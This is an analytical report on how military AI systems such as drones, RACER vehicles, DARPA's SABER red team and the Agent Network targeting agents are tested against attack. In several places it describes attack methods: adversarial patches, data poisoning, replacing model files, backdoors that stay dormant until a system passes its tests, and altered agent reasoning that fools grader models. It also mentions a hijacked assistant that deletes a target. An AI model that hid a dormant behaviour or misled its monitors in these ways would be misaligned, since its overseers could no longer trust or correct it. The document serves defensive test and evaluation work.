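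Later reports are more favourable, but not all of them are. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a commander who flies the HX-2 says it is vulnerable to electronic warfare, like most drones. The crew abandoned one flight when the sky clouded over and the pilot had trouble navigating. On a later flight, in better weather, they hit a truck. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front to judge the drone's wartime performance.

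By October an industry source spoke of thousands of missions since the previous autumn, and said Ukrainian users valued the HX-2 near Donetsk because Russian jamming of Starlink, the satellite internet service, kept other drones away. The same article, *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026), reports Helsing's claim of a "100% strike rate" in a three-week European trial with satellite navigation fully jammed. That is encouraging evidence about navigation, but the earlier complaint concerned the link to the operator, which uses a separate radio signal. A drone that does well against one kind of jamming can still do badly against the other.

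Makers have a commercial reason to stress successes, and anonymous critics may be describing old versions of the drones. GovExec's *US-made jam-resistant drones helped Ukrainians cut through Russia EW* (2024) reports that the American V-BAT flew 100 kilometres past the front in August 2024 and found Russian air-defence missiles, but the account comes from the president of the company that makes it. Together, the cases suggest that Western drones often met worse jamming than their designers had planned for and that some improved with use. They contain almost nothing about attempts to break into the drones' software.

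### RACER

DARPA's RACER programme, which began in 2021, developed software for driving ground vehicles off-road at useful speeds without GPS or a mapped route. In October 2025 an Army engineer brigade used a heavy RACER vehicle at Fort Hood in Texas to demonstrate clearing a path through a minefield. In November, soldiers playing the enemy in an exercise at the National Training Center in California sent smaller RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance, according to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026).

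These trials are good evidence that a vehicle can find its way over rough ground without satellites. In the November exercise, soldiers rather than engineers gave the vehicles their tasks. Driving without GPS removes one thing an enemy can jam, but a scout vehicle still has to send back what it finds. DARPA's account does not describe any jamming of that link or any cyber attack on the vehicles.

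DARPA designed the software to run on any ground vehicle with suitable sensors, so several types could share the same flaw. Its programme manager says that retraining for new terrain now takes a day instead of weeks. Faster retraining helps a unit newly arrived in unfamiliar terrain, but it leaves testers much less time to find poisoned data before the new model is on the vehicles.

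## How resilience is tested, from simulation to operational red teams

No single test can find every way a deployed AI system might fail. Running a detector on stored pictures won't show that its computer overheats, and flying a drone over a clear range won't show that someone has tampered with its model. Military testers therefore work up from cheap tests of single parts to trials in which soldiers use the whole system.

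### Six tests for one drone

Testers of the vehicle-finding drone first run the detector alone on labelled pictures kept out of its training data, then on copies with added dust, noise or adversarial patterns, and count the missed vehicles and false alarms. At 30 pictures a second, 10,000 pictures take less than six minutes, so testers can repeat the test for each type of vehicle and weather, and for both the original and compressed models. But the test leaves out delays in receiving pictures, as well as the tracker, radio and operator. If the pictures come from the same flights as the training data, the score will also overstate how well the detector works elsewhere.

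In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the drone's real computer sits on a bench, connected to a simulator. The simulator generates the image the camera would see and sends it to the computer, which looks for vehicles and sends back steering commands. The simulator then moves the simulated drone and generates the next image. This exposes timing faults, such as a detector that slows down in the heat and loses a turning car. Testers can also feed false speeds into the data bus without risking an aircraft. The test's main weakness is that the simulated images bypass the real lens and are usually cleaner than real ones. An attack that works in simulation may also fail outdoors, as Shrestha and colleagues' printed decal did.

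Testers can study radio link failures with a network emulator, a computer between the drone and the operator's station that delays, drops or blocks data. They can replay the same 40-second outage a hundred times, at different points in a mission, and record whether the software detects the break and what the drone does next. Nobody could repeat a real jamming attack so exactly, and jamming outdoors also disrupts other people's radios. However, the emulator does not reproduce the hills and antennas that determine how far jamming reaches, or an enemy who changes frequency when the drone does.

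In a cooperative cyber test, the testers have documents, user accounts and the maker's help, and they look for as many flaws as possible. They might discover, for example, that a drone accepts an unsigned model file. This finds flaws quickly, but it doesn't show whether an enemy could reach them or whether the unit using the drone would notice an attack.

In an adversarial cyber test, a red team tries to disrupt the mission while the unit's defenders try to stop it. The team might trick a technician into opening a malicious email, use that access to reach the maintenance laptop, replace the model file and wait to see whether anyone notices on the next flight. A red team needs only one working route, so it may leave many other flaws unexplored. If it fails, the defences may be good, or the team may have run out of time.

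Finally, in an operational test, an ordinary unit uses the drones on a realistic mission, ideally facing decoys, jamming and a red team all at once. The test can show that an operator watching four drones ignores the warnings, or that the crew copes well by eye when the detector fails. But the budget may cover only a dozen flights, which limits what the results can prove, and safety rules exclude some of the most dangerous conditions.

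LRASM, a US anti-ship missile that uses its own sensors to find a ship after launch, shows how long the later stages can take. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Navy began collecting data for the current version's operational test in July 2024. In March 2025 its aircraft fired seven of the missiles at a moving target. The firings had so far taken place in benign weather and threat conditions, and simulations were meant to cover harsher ones. The Navy held a cooperative cyber test in May and expected to hold the adversarial one in the last three months of the year, though it was already fielding the missile.

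A drone that passes all six tests can still fail when several problems coincide. A hot computer and a slow link might each be tolerable alone, but together they could show the operator a box where the truck used to be. Six conditions, each present or absent, make 64 combinations, and flying each combination ten times would take 640 flights. Testers can run all 64 in simulation and fly only the worst few. DOT&E also recommends design of experiments, a statistical method for choosing a small set of trials that gives as much information as possible.

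### A number for resilience

DTE&A, the Pentagon's office for developmental testing, wants early cyber tests to check that a system can report an attack, that someone or something can limit the harm during the mission, and that the system can recover lost critical functions. Yes-or-no results omit important details, such as whether recovery takes five minutes or five hours.

A common measure of resilience compares two areas on a graph of mission performance over time. Let P(t) be performance at time t after the attack begins, and P₀(t) what it would have been without the attack. Over a window of length W,

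R = [ area under P(t) from 0 to W ] / [ area under P₀(t) from 0 to W ].

A score of 1 means that the attack cost nothing, and 0 means that the mission stopped completely for the whole window.

Suppose a unit's drones normally find 12 vehicles an hour, and an attacker corrupts the detector. The window is two hours.

| Minutes after the attack begins | What the unit does | Share of normal performance |
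|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | Carries on without noticing | 25% |
| 20 to 50 | Searches by eye on plain video while a technician reloads a clean model | 60% |
| 50 to 120 | Works normally | 100% |

The resilience score is

R = (20 × 0.25 + 30 × 0.60 + 70 × 1) / 120 = 93/120 = 0.775,

so the unit finds about 19 vehicles in place of 24. The time to detect is 20 minutes. The time to recover is 50 minutes from the start of the attack, or 30 from its detection, so testers need to specify which they mean.

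The score helps engineers decide what to fix. If a better alarm cut the time to detect to 5 minutes and the repair still took 30, the score would rise to 0.87. If engineers instead hardened the detector so that it kept 50 per cent of its performance in the first 20 minutes, the score would be 0.82, so the alarm is the better choice in this example.

The score also depends on the length of the test window. Over eight hours, the unit would score 0.94 under the same attack, because it works normally for most of that time. Testers should therefore set the window before the test, based on the length of the mission. The formula also counts every minute equally, although 20 bad minutes matter far more if a convoy passes during them. Because it compares a system only with its own undisturbed performance, a poor detector that finds 40 per cent of vehicles with or without an attack scores a perfect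 1. A commander also needs the undisturbed figure and a separate count of wrong targets.

### FAIREST and its simulated minefield

SERC's FAIREST framework defines resilience by four abilities, which correspond roughly to parts of the performance curve. If a system resists an attack, its performance doesn't drop. If it absorbs the attack, the drop is small, and if it recovers, performance returns toward its earlier level. A system that adapts would do better when the same attack comes again.

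The project included an experiment in a simulated minefield. This setting suits this kind of measurement because a vehicle crossing a minefield has to keep moving without hitting anything, so testers can score its progress and losses continuously. For example, a drone might be marking mines for a ground vehicle when an attack makes its detector miss half of them. FAIREST would require the system to detect the drop in performance, determine whether the camera or the model was at fault, respond (perhaps by slowing down and sending a second drone) and test the repaired detector before relying on it again.

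Noticing the drop is the hardest of these steps in the field. The simulator contains a list of every mine, so a tester knows at once that the detector has missed some. A real drone has no such list, and a stretch with few detections could just have few mines. The drone would need another check, such as a second sensor or dummy mines in known places.

Simulation lets testers repeat one attack hundreds of times, with and without a defence, which they would not do with live mines. Such an experiment is good evidence that a test procedure works and can rank defences, but weak evidence about how resilient any fielded vehicle is, because the simulator's builders decide how its sensors fail.

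### Guidebooks for testing AI

The Pentagon's 2020 guidebook on cyber testing divides the work into six phases. Testers first study the security requirements and then map the attack surface. During development, they carry out a cooperative search for flaws and an adversarial test, and they later repeat both kinds of test in operational conditions.

Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel who manages DARPA's SABER programme, compared this with AI security testing in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a briefing for companies. By his account, AI security testers had only considered requirements and attack surfaces in the abstract and looked for flaws in isolated components, and the adversarial phases did not exist. He also wrote that the Pentagon had no proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams and no testing ground where they could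 combine physical and digital attacks.

Bastian's complaint is too bleak about written guidance. The Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, and its developmental testers published a guidebook on AI-enabled systems early in 2025. The complaint is more convincing about people and facilities, because these documents help a test team plan but don't supply people who can build a working attack on a military detector, or a place to try it.

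### SABER

SABER is DARPA's attempt to build an operational red team. The programme's premise, according to its web page, *SABER*, is that "the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems remain largely unknown". The page says this is because the Pentagon has a limited ability to test deployed systems for these weaknesses, and because attacks known from research have not been demonstrated in operational settings.

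DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks can do and leaves open whether attacks would reach it in practice. It does not claim that military AI is insecure. Most researchers behind those results had direct access to a model's inputs and weights, and DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that laboratory findings may not carry over to real operations. The true risk could therefore be much lower than laboratory results indicate, or higher if an enemy combines methods that researchers have studied separately.

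#### Combining four kinds of attack

The programme groups its tools under the acronym PACE, for physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare. An "AI kill chain" is a sequence of steps that uses such tools to make an AI component fail. Against the example drone, a red team might break into a maintenance computer and copy the detector (cyber), calculate a pattern that the detector misses (adversarial AI), print it on weatherproof sheets for truck roofs (physical), and jam the video link so that the operator cannot spot the trucks by eye (electronic warfare). Each step makes up for a weakness in another. For example, the pattern would be less effective if the red team had not copied the detector, and an operator with good video could spot trucks that the detector misses.

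Bastian hypothesizes that a red team with the latest PACE tools can assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without them. This is very likely true, so it would be more useful to learn how much the tools add and which are worth their cost.

SABER's call for proposals limits the red team to attacks that work through the AI. The team may hack into a vehicle to alter the model's weights or the camera's data, but it may not take over the steering directly. The limit makes sense for an experiment about AI, because without it the team might win every time by ordinary hacking and learn nothing about the model. However, a vehicle that does well in SABER could still be easy to hijack, because direct takeover isn't tested.

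#### The ground and air exercises

DARPA planned two nine-month exercises. In the first, a ground vehicle drives itself across rough terrain to a goal while the red team tries to reduce its average speed. The vehicle will probably have cameras, thermal sensors, lidar, radar and satellite navigation. A questioner in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) assumed that the vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme, and DARPA did not correct this in its answer. If so, SABER would test a RACER vehicle under attack, which DARPA does not mention in its account of RACER's own trials.

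In the second exercise, the red team tries to make a small helicopter-type drone fail its reconnaissance or strike mission. The drone probably has only ordinary and thermal cameras.

Each exercise has four experiments of about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first, the red team uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. In the later ones, it adds tools that companies have developed for the programme. DARPA also plans to include a working pipeline for retraining the models, so that the red team can try to poison the data. DARPA did not promise that the vehicle's developers would train on whatever data the red team planted, so this is a fairer test than most laboratory studies of poisoning.

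#### How much the attackers know

Under the call for proposals, the red team starts with no passwords, model weights or pre-installed backdoors and has to gain access as part of the attack. The later FAQ added that the experiments would compare white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, which is the most restricted.

Comparing these levels could be the most useful part of the programme. Suppose an attack cuts the vehicle's speed by 60 per cent when the team has the model, and by 10 per cent when it doesn't. The army would then know that keeping the model file secret greatly weakens the attack, and that it should change the model if the enemy captures a vehicle. If the two figures were 60 and 55 per cent, secrecy would give almost no protection and the developers would have to fix the model itself.

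#### Scoring the red team

DARPA scores the red team with

ARTE = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ_cC).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so an attack that halves the vehicle's speed gives P = 0.5. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The weights θ add up to 1 and can differ between the two exercises. The goal is to raise the score above the baseline by 10 per cent in the second experiment, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth.

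The score can rise even when the damage stays the same. Suppose the weights are equal and the first attack has P = 0.8, T = 1 and C = 1, for a score of 1.07. If the team later does the same damage with T = 0.5 and C = 0.7, the score rises 40 per cent to 1.5. Cheaper and faster attacks do change the threat, because more enemies can afford them. But a commander who wants to know how much the vehicle might slow down needs to see P on its own.

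The experiments also can't fully separate the effect of better tools from the effect of practice. The red team meets the same type of vehicle four times in nine months, and would probably improve even with its original tools. A second team that kept the original tools throughout would allow a cleaner comparison.

#### What SABER has produced so far

As of early December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published any results from the exercises. The company Kitware (2026) announced in May that it had won a two-year, $4 million SABER contract that includes field tests. If the 24-month schedule began about then, the ground exercise would run from around September 2026 to May 2027, and the drone exercise would end in early 2028.

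The public may not learn much even then, because much of the work is secret and participants need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. A lack of published failures will therefore be poor evidence that the vehicles withstood the attacks. The Pentagon's testers should learn more, since SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* lists DOT&E among the programme's partners, along with US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency.

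SABER excludes language models. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red-teaming generative AI but was not focused on the older kinds of machine learning built into battlefield systems. That division of labour was reasonable in 2025, but companies mostly test their own products. A command-post assistant with access to intelligence reports and a target list needs testing against the same kind of combined attack, with a planted report, a stolen password and a jammed link. The programme also does not include improving defences, although the red team will share its findings with the developers.

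### DOT&E's results for fiscal 2025

The best public evidence on how military systems perform at the end of the test sequence comes from DOT&E, which oversaw the testing of 173 systems in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Its figures cover weapons and military software in general, from ships to radios, with no separate count for AI. The office's report has no separate entry for Maven or the Army's NGC2 platform.

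DOT&E also judged the tests themselves, rating them adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for 6 and inadequate for 4, which is similar to previous years. In some of the weaker cases, a service had begun fielding a system before any operational test, or had tested a different version from the one it fielded.

The office then judged how well the systems worked. "Suitable" here means, roughly, that troops can rely on the equipment and keep it running.

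| DOT&E's judgement | Fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

Of the 12 systems assessed for survivability, four were not survivable and two were only partly survivable, mainly because they were vulnerable to cyber attack. Survivability also covers missiles, jamming and other threats, so these results don't measure cyber resilience alone.

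The rise from 30 to 50 per cent is encouraging, but 12 systems are too few to establish a trend. If the underlying share were still 30 per cent, six or more of 12 systems would be survivable about one time in eight. The office also assesses a different set of systems each year. It is safer to conclude that serious cyber weaknesses are still common in systems that reach this stage. AI-enabled systems are unlikely to be free of them, since they have the same kinds of software and networks plus a model.

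DOT&E also reports that networks or subsystems were sometimes off limits to cyber testers. Owners of networks that support real operations have good reason to be careful, because a red team could bring a network down by accident, but an enemy could still attack the systems that testers had to avoid. If a drone passes its cyber test while the server that distributes its models is off limits, the result doesn't cover one of the best ways to attack the whole fleet. Testing a copy of the server would be a good compromise, provided the copy has the same software, settings and user accounts.

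### Red teams on working networks

DOT&E also runs a Cyber Assessment Program, which examines whole commands and their networks. It supported more than 70 events in fiscal 2025, many of them during large military exercises. Physical break-in teams carried out nine missions and found weaknesses at several facilities that would have let an intruder reach the networks inside. An intruder with that access could alter an AI system's training data or copy its model.

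Some findings were good. Red teams are finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. Navy ships carrying a specialist cyber team reported more incidents during red team attacks, which DOT&E took as a sign of better detection. Six assessments of the Joint Fires Network, which shares targeting information between forces, found possible flaws early enough for the developers to start fixing them.

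Red teams may be finding access harder because defenses have improved or because the teams lack resources. According to the same passage, they need more. A foreign intelligence service can spend a year on one network, while a red team may have only weeks. DOT&E has begun to address this with campaigns in which red teams keep their access for long periods and use it against several commands, as a real intruder would.

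Exercises also limit what a successful red team can do. Commanders were cautious about attacks that might disrupt the training, which is understandable when thousands of people have gathered for it, and allowed controlled, low-impact effects. The assessments are therefore better evidence of whether an attacker can get in than of how a headquarters would fight after losing its main software for a day.

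AI had only a small part in this work, and what was done on AI was serious but mostly preparatory. One of the programme's 72 listed events was devoted to AI and machine learning. In October 2024 its staff took part in an event that paired attacking and defending AI tools, and it later hosted three working groups to review methods for assessing AI. DOT&E also completed a report for the Senate on testing whether AI systems can survive attack.

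### Shortages of ranges, jammers and red teams

Even a good test plan depends on suitable ranges and realistic threats to test against. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* reports that modern weapons need far more airspace than the ranges have. It also says the ranges need more jammers and radio transmitters, and more varied ones, to reproduce the crowded signals of a war with a major power. For uncrewed vehicles, DOT&E wants permanent test areas with their own radio frequencies and up-to-date stand-ins for enemy equipment.

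These shortages have affected the Navy's SEWIP programme, which upgrades the electronic-warfare equipment on its ships. DOT&E has recommended better threat simulators for the programme every year since fiscal 2021, but several of the most demanding threats were still unavailable for testing in 2025. Bad weather and problems on the ship also prevented that year's planned test. A drone developer testing how a detector performs under modern jamming could face the same shortage and might end up using whatever jammer is available.

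Simulation can fill part of the gap, but it has to be checked against reality. DOT&E reports that rivals are developing weapons faster than engineers can build validated models of them. Recent shipboard electronic-warfare programmes had only two threat models validated by the intelligence agencies. DOT&E rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy during the year because there weren't enough resources to validate the simulations they relied on.

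Skilled red-team members are also scarce. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E already called the shortfalls in red-team staff and resources "persistent". The latest list includes requests for more testers and red-team members, with more expertise in cloud systems, in equipment that exchanges data by radio, and in AI used for attack and defence. An AI-enabled drone fleet might involve all of these. The office also plans to study the effect of recent cuts to testing staff.

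Frequent software updates make the shortage worse. DOT&E's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)* describes a set of tools for US cyber forces. Developers release new versions of these tools continually, and the services' test agencies could not keep up. The services therefore fielded several capabilities with insufficient testing, and nobody ran an operational test of the whole architecture in fiscal 2025.

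The same arithmetic applies to AI models. Suppose an adversarial test takes a red team six weeks, including preparation, so one team can do between eight and nine a year. Testing 20 AI systems once every two years would take ten tests a year, a little more than one team's work. If each system received a new model every three months and every model were tested, that would take 80 tests a year and more than nine teams. Testers could instead run automated attacks on every new model and send in the red team only after a major change, but they would first need evidence that the automated attacks find the problems a red team would.

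## What a passed test can and cannot prove

Suppose a drone completes 300 test missions without a failure. This is good evidence that it fails on less than 1 per cent of missions in conditions like those of the test. It is much weaker evidence of how often the drone will fail once an enemy has studied it, or after a software update.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester looks for the highest p that would still produce such a clean record 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

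p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, a tester needs 29 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 10 per cent, 299 for 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. A dozen successful flights, which may be all that an operational test allows, cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 22 per cent. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 470 trials in total, rather than 299, to support the 1 per cent claim.

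A drone that fails 1 per cent of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure about one time in 20. If 20 companies each ran those trials on such a drone, on average one of them could advertise a perfect record.

The formula also assumes the trials are independent, but 300 video frames of one truck are closer to one trial than to 300. Suppose the 300 results come from ten flights over 30 vehicles each, and results within a flight have a correlation of 0.2 because they share the same light and dust. Statisticians would divide the number of trials by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.2, or 6.8. That leaves the equivalent of 44 independent trials and raises the bound from 1 per cent to about 6.6 per cent.

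Even so, a clean result can be strong evidence. Kaur (2026), of the security company APIsec, calculated in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* how much one result should change a tester's mind. A run of 520 trials without a failure multiplies the odds that the failure rate is 0.5 per cent rather than 1 per cent by about 14. The same run hardly helps a tester choose between 0.05 and 0.1 per cent, because it multiplies the odds of the lower rate by only 1.3. Tests of a practical size can therefore settle questions about common failures but not about rare ones, however disastrous.

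*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical certificates for AI agents. The main risk it identifies is that people will treat these certificates as unconditional claims of safety, when they depend on modelling assumptions that audits do not test.

### Why an enemy breaks the calculation

An attacker can choose the conditions a system faces, whereas a trial only samples them. A detector that finds 98 per cent of vehicles in a large, fair test will miss, on average, one of 50 enemy trucks driven past it in similar conditions. But if the vehicles it missed in the test had something in common that the enemy can copy, such as netting hung low over the cab, all 50 trucks could get past.

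A system with a low overall failure rate can still fail often in a rare condition. If F is the upper bound on the overall failure rate and w is the share of trials that included a particular condition, the failure rate in that condition can be at most F/w, even if every failure happened there. With F at 1 per cent, a condition that made up 30 per cent of the trials can have a failure rate of at most 3.3 per cent. For a type of netting used in only 1 per cent of the trials, the limit is 100 per cent, so the test has not ruled out that the netting defeats the system every time.

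Testers can run separate trials for each condition. For 20 conditions, they would need about 300 trials without a failure per condition, or about 600 per condition if they want 95 per cent confidence in all 20 claims together. The larger figure comes to 12,000 trials in total, which would cover only the conditions somebody had thought to test.

Searching for a failure often takes the enemy less effort than ruling one out takes the tester. If a fraction p of the arrangements an enemy can try will fool the detector, about 3/p random tries give a 95 per cent chance of finding one. A tester needs the same number of trials, all without a failure, to rule out a failure rate of p with 95 per cent confidence. For a 2 per cent failure rate, that means 150 pictures, which a captured drone could process in five seconds. The side that runs more trials has the advantage. If the detector fails on 0.5 per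 cent of arrangements, a tester has a 22 per cent chance of seeing no failure in 300 trials, while an enemy who runs 3,000 is almost certain to find one.

An enemy can exploit only some of a system's failures. A detector may fail when low sun shines through fog, which nobody can arrange, or on a single frame, which won't affect the tracker. Testers can estimate the share of failures that are exploitable only by attacking the system. Mathematical guarantees such as certified radii cover every possible change up to a certain size, but for images that size is far smaller than the change a patch makes.

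A red team can provide much better evidence than random trials if it breaks weak systems much more often than strong ones. If a team that would break 90 per cent of weak systems and 10 per cent of strong ones fails to break a drone, the odds that the drone is strong rise ninefold. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 trials without a failure to provide as much evidence about failures that happen once in a thousand tries. If the team would break 90 per cent of weak systems and 85 per cent of strong ones, its failure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

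An army could estimate these rates by having the red team attack some drones with planted flaws and others that engineers have hardened. Without such figures, a report that a red team tried for six weeks and failed is hard to interpret.

Some attacks cannot be ruled out by any test before deployment. The National Academies committee called testing every possible backdoor trigger intractable, and suggested that testers simulate a backdoor attack and check that a monitor detects the change in the model's behaviour. More generally, Singh (2026) proved in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that finite tests cannot rule out an adversary who stays inactive until a system has passed, so some monitoring has to continue after deployment.

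### A short assurance case for the drone

An assurance case sets out claims about a system, with the evidence and argument for them. The one below uses invented results to support the overall claim that, for the next three months in one region, the example drone is fit to find vehicles by day and to attack only those its operator has confirmed.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The drone finds at least 90 per cent of vehicles in clear air and dust | It missed 15 vehicles in 300 separate passes | The dust, ground and vehicles in the trials resemble those in the region |
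| 2. After losing its link, it attacks only a target the operator has confirmed | A proof about the weapon-release software, and 300 simulated link failures without an error | The rule is in ordinary software, so a wrong label from the detector cannot override it |
| 3. An enemy cannot push the detection rate below 60 per cent | A red team with a copy of the model pushed it down to 70 per cent in six weeks | **Weakest link:** the enemy will do little better than the red team |
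| 4. Every drone runs the tested version | Each drone checks the signature on its model file before flight | Nobody has stolen the signing key |

Fifteen misses in 300 passes put the miss rate below about 8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, so the first claim has some room for error and could still hold if the region differs slightly from the test range. The second claim is also well supported, but the unit would still need evidence that the tracker stays on the confirmed truck and does not drift to a bus beside it.

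The third claim depends on a guess about the enemy's skill. The red team's result may be accurate, but an enemy could spend a year on the problem. Another six weeks of the same testing would help only a little. It would be better to narrow the claim to enemies who do not have the model file, and require a new model whenever a drone falls into enemy hands. The operator could also search some areas on plain video, so that a pattern that fools the model would not hide every vehicle.

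### Agent Network and the assumptions behind test methods

An assurance case is harder to write for software that chooses its own steps. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, is building such software in Agent Network. Officials say in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the network's agents will turn intelligence into options for commanders within seconds but will not select or strike targets on their own. The officials also promise "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

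The main contractors include Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. According to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), the project aims to put agents inside command systems such as Maven. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, plans to deploy the first targeting agents within the programme's first year and says it takes "calculated risks" to deliver technology quickly.

Richard and colleagues used Agent Network to ask whether current test methods could fulfil such a promise. They screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed a dozen experts. They found that these practices rest on eight assumptions, which they sorted into four groups, and they argue that agents weaken all eight.

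| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide the system's behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | It works out new sequences of actions as it runs |
| Specifiability | They can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to search |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and databases stays fixed | It may gain tools or other agents after approval |
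| Stability | Repeated trials are independent and come from the same process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over between runs |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory can change its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | It reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass each other text that they write during the mission |
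| Supervisability | An operator can understand the system and stop it in time | It may act faster than a person can check |

In one of their scenarios, an agent recommends where to send military units. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas and, an hour before the main attack starts, moving the unit that screens it. A conventional test plan might class both proposals as "reassign a unit" and test only one example. If the tester picked the maintenance unit, the agent would pass, even though the second proposal would leave the main force exposed.

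In another scenario, an agent maintains a shared map for a group of ships. When the watch changes, the new officer inherits the agent's conclusions and observations with no label to tell them apart. Suppose the agent guessed on Monday that a radar contact was a fishing boat. On Thursday it may still treat that guess as an observation, and the guess may affect how it handles later contacts. Nobody has installed new software, so under normal practice nothing prompts a new test.

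Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a 50-step task correctly only 61 per cent of the time. Safety results for individual models also may not hold when the models are combined. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by using two models together, but less than 3 per cent of the time from either model alone. The attacker chose how to combine the models, so the 43 per cent figure is not an estimate for a staff system.

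The review acknowledges that classified programmes may already have better methods, and that it inferred the problems from how agents and tests work without running an operational test. It also acknowledges that it did not assess methods for testing human supervision, which is central to Agent Network's promise that commanders stay in charge. The review is good evidence that somebody needs to explain how the promised tests would support claims about the system in use, but these limits mean it doesn't show that Agent Network is unsafe.

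Counting approvals alone would not show whether commanders are in charge because, as Richard and colleagues point out, approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when officers stop checking. Testers could tell which is happening by planting wrong options in an exercise. If officers approve 98 per cent of all options but reject 57 of 60 planted errors, they are probably checking. If they reject only five of the 60, the human check is adding little.

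Keeping track of the agents is another problem. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), an intelligence security official who does not work directly on the programme called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the department's general AI platform had deployed more than 60,000 agents. Most probably do office work, and a low-risk agent needs far less evidence than one that proposes targets. But to tell the two apart, the Pentagon has to know what each agent can access.

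### Narrower claims that expire

Richard and colleagues think testers can recover confidence by making narrower claims, provided the test methods mature. They propose four kinds.

The first limits the mission to something testers can sample, such as "this agent suggests reconnaissance flights for one brigade, using four named sources". "This agent supports targeting" is too broad to test. The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose developers declare the roads, weather and speeds a car can handle. It is harder to apply in war because an enemy will try to push the agent outside its declared limits.

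The second concerns every step the agent takes. A test of the final answer alone would pass the hijacked assistant that deletes a target and then answers correctly about the bridge. Testers can ask another language model to grade the long records of these steps, but they need to test the grader too. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a grader's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

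A third kind of claim, the easiest to support, relies on rules that ordinary software enforces on an agent's tool calls. The fourth describes how much results vary. Testers run the same task many times with the same starting memory and report the spread, so that two headquarters that get different plans can tell whether the difference is normal.

Such claims should also expire. Richard and colleagues want the decision to field a system to be a continuing one, with stated conditions under which the evidence stops being valid and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. One such condition could be a measured change in behaviour, even without a software update. Engineers could detect this by giving a frozen copy of the approved agent a sample of the live agent's inputs and comparing their answers. If the answers start to diverge, the live agent's accumulated memory is a likely cause. Another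 option, taken from medical device regulation, is to approve a limited range of future changes in advance.

Strict expiry could leave a unit without a useful system in the middle of a battle. An agent whose evidence has expired could lose permission to edit lists but still answer questions until testers catch up. Expiry dates also have to be realistic. At five trials a day, 300 trials take 60 days, so if a new model arrived every month, no version would complete its test.

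For a detector, some of the old evidence can carry over. A new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two give different answers, so

P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(the two versions differ).

Suppose the old version passed 300 clean trials, and the old and new versions agree on 3,000 pictures recorded in the same conditions. The new version's failure rate is then below about 1.1 per cent, with at least 90 per cent confidence because either of the two bounds could be wrong. The comparison needs no new flights, but it covers only ordinary conditions, since versions that agree on recorded pictures may still fail against different patches. It is also less useful for an agent, because the new version might have searched for information that the recording does not contain.

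### How civil aviation bounds rare failures

Civil aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, a rate too low to confirm by testing alone. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the equivalent calculation for software: showing a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. At one hour per run, a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years.

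Engineers reach the number by analysing the design. They can measure how often a single flight computer fails. If each of two computers fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Engineers also look for common causes, such as a shared power supply, that would make this calculation wrong. For software, regulators rely mainly on a strict development process, in which developers trace each requirement to the code and its tests.

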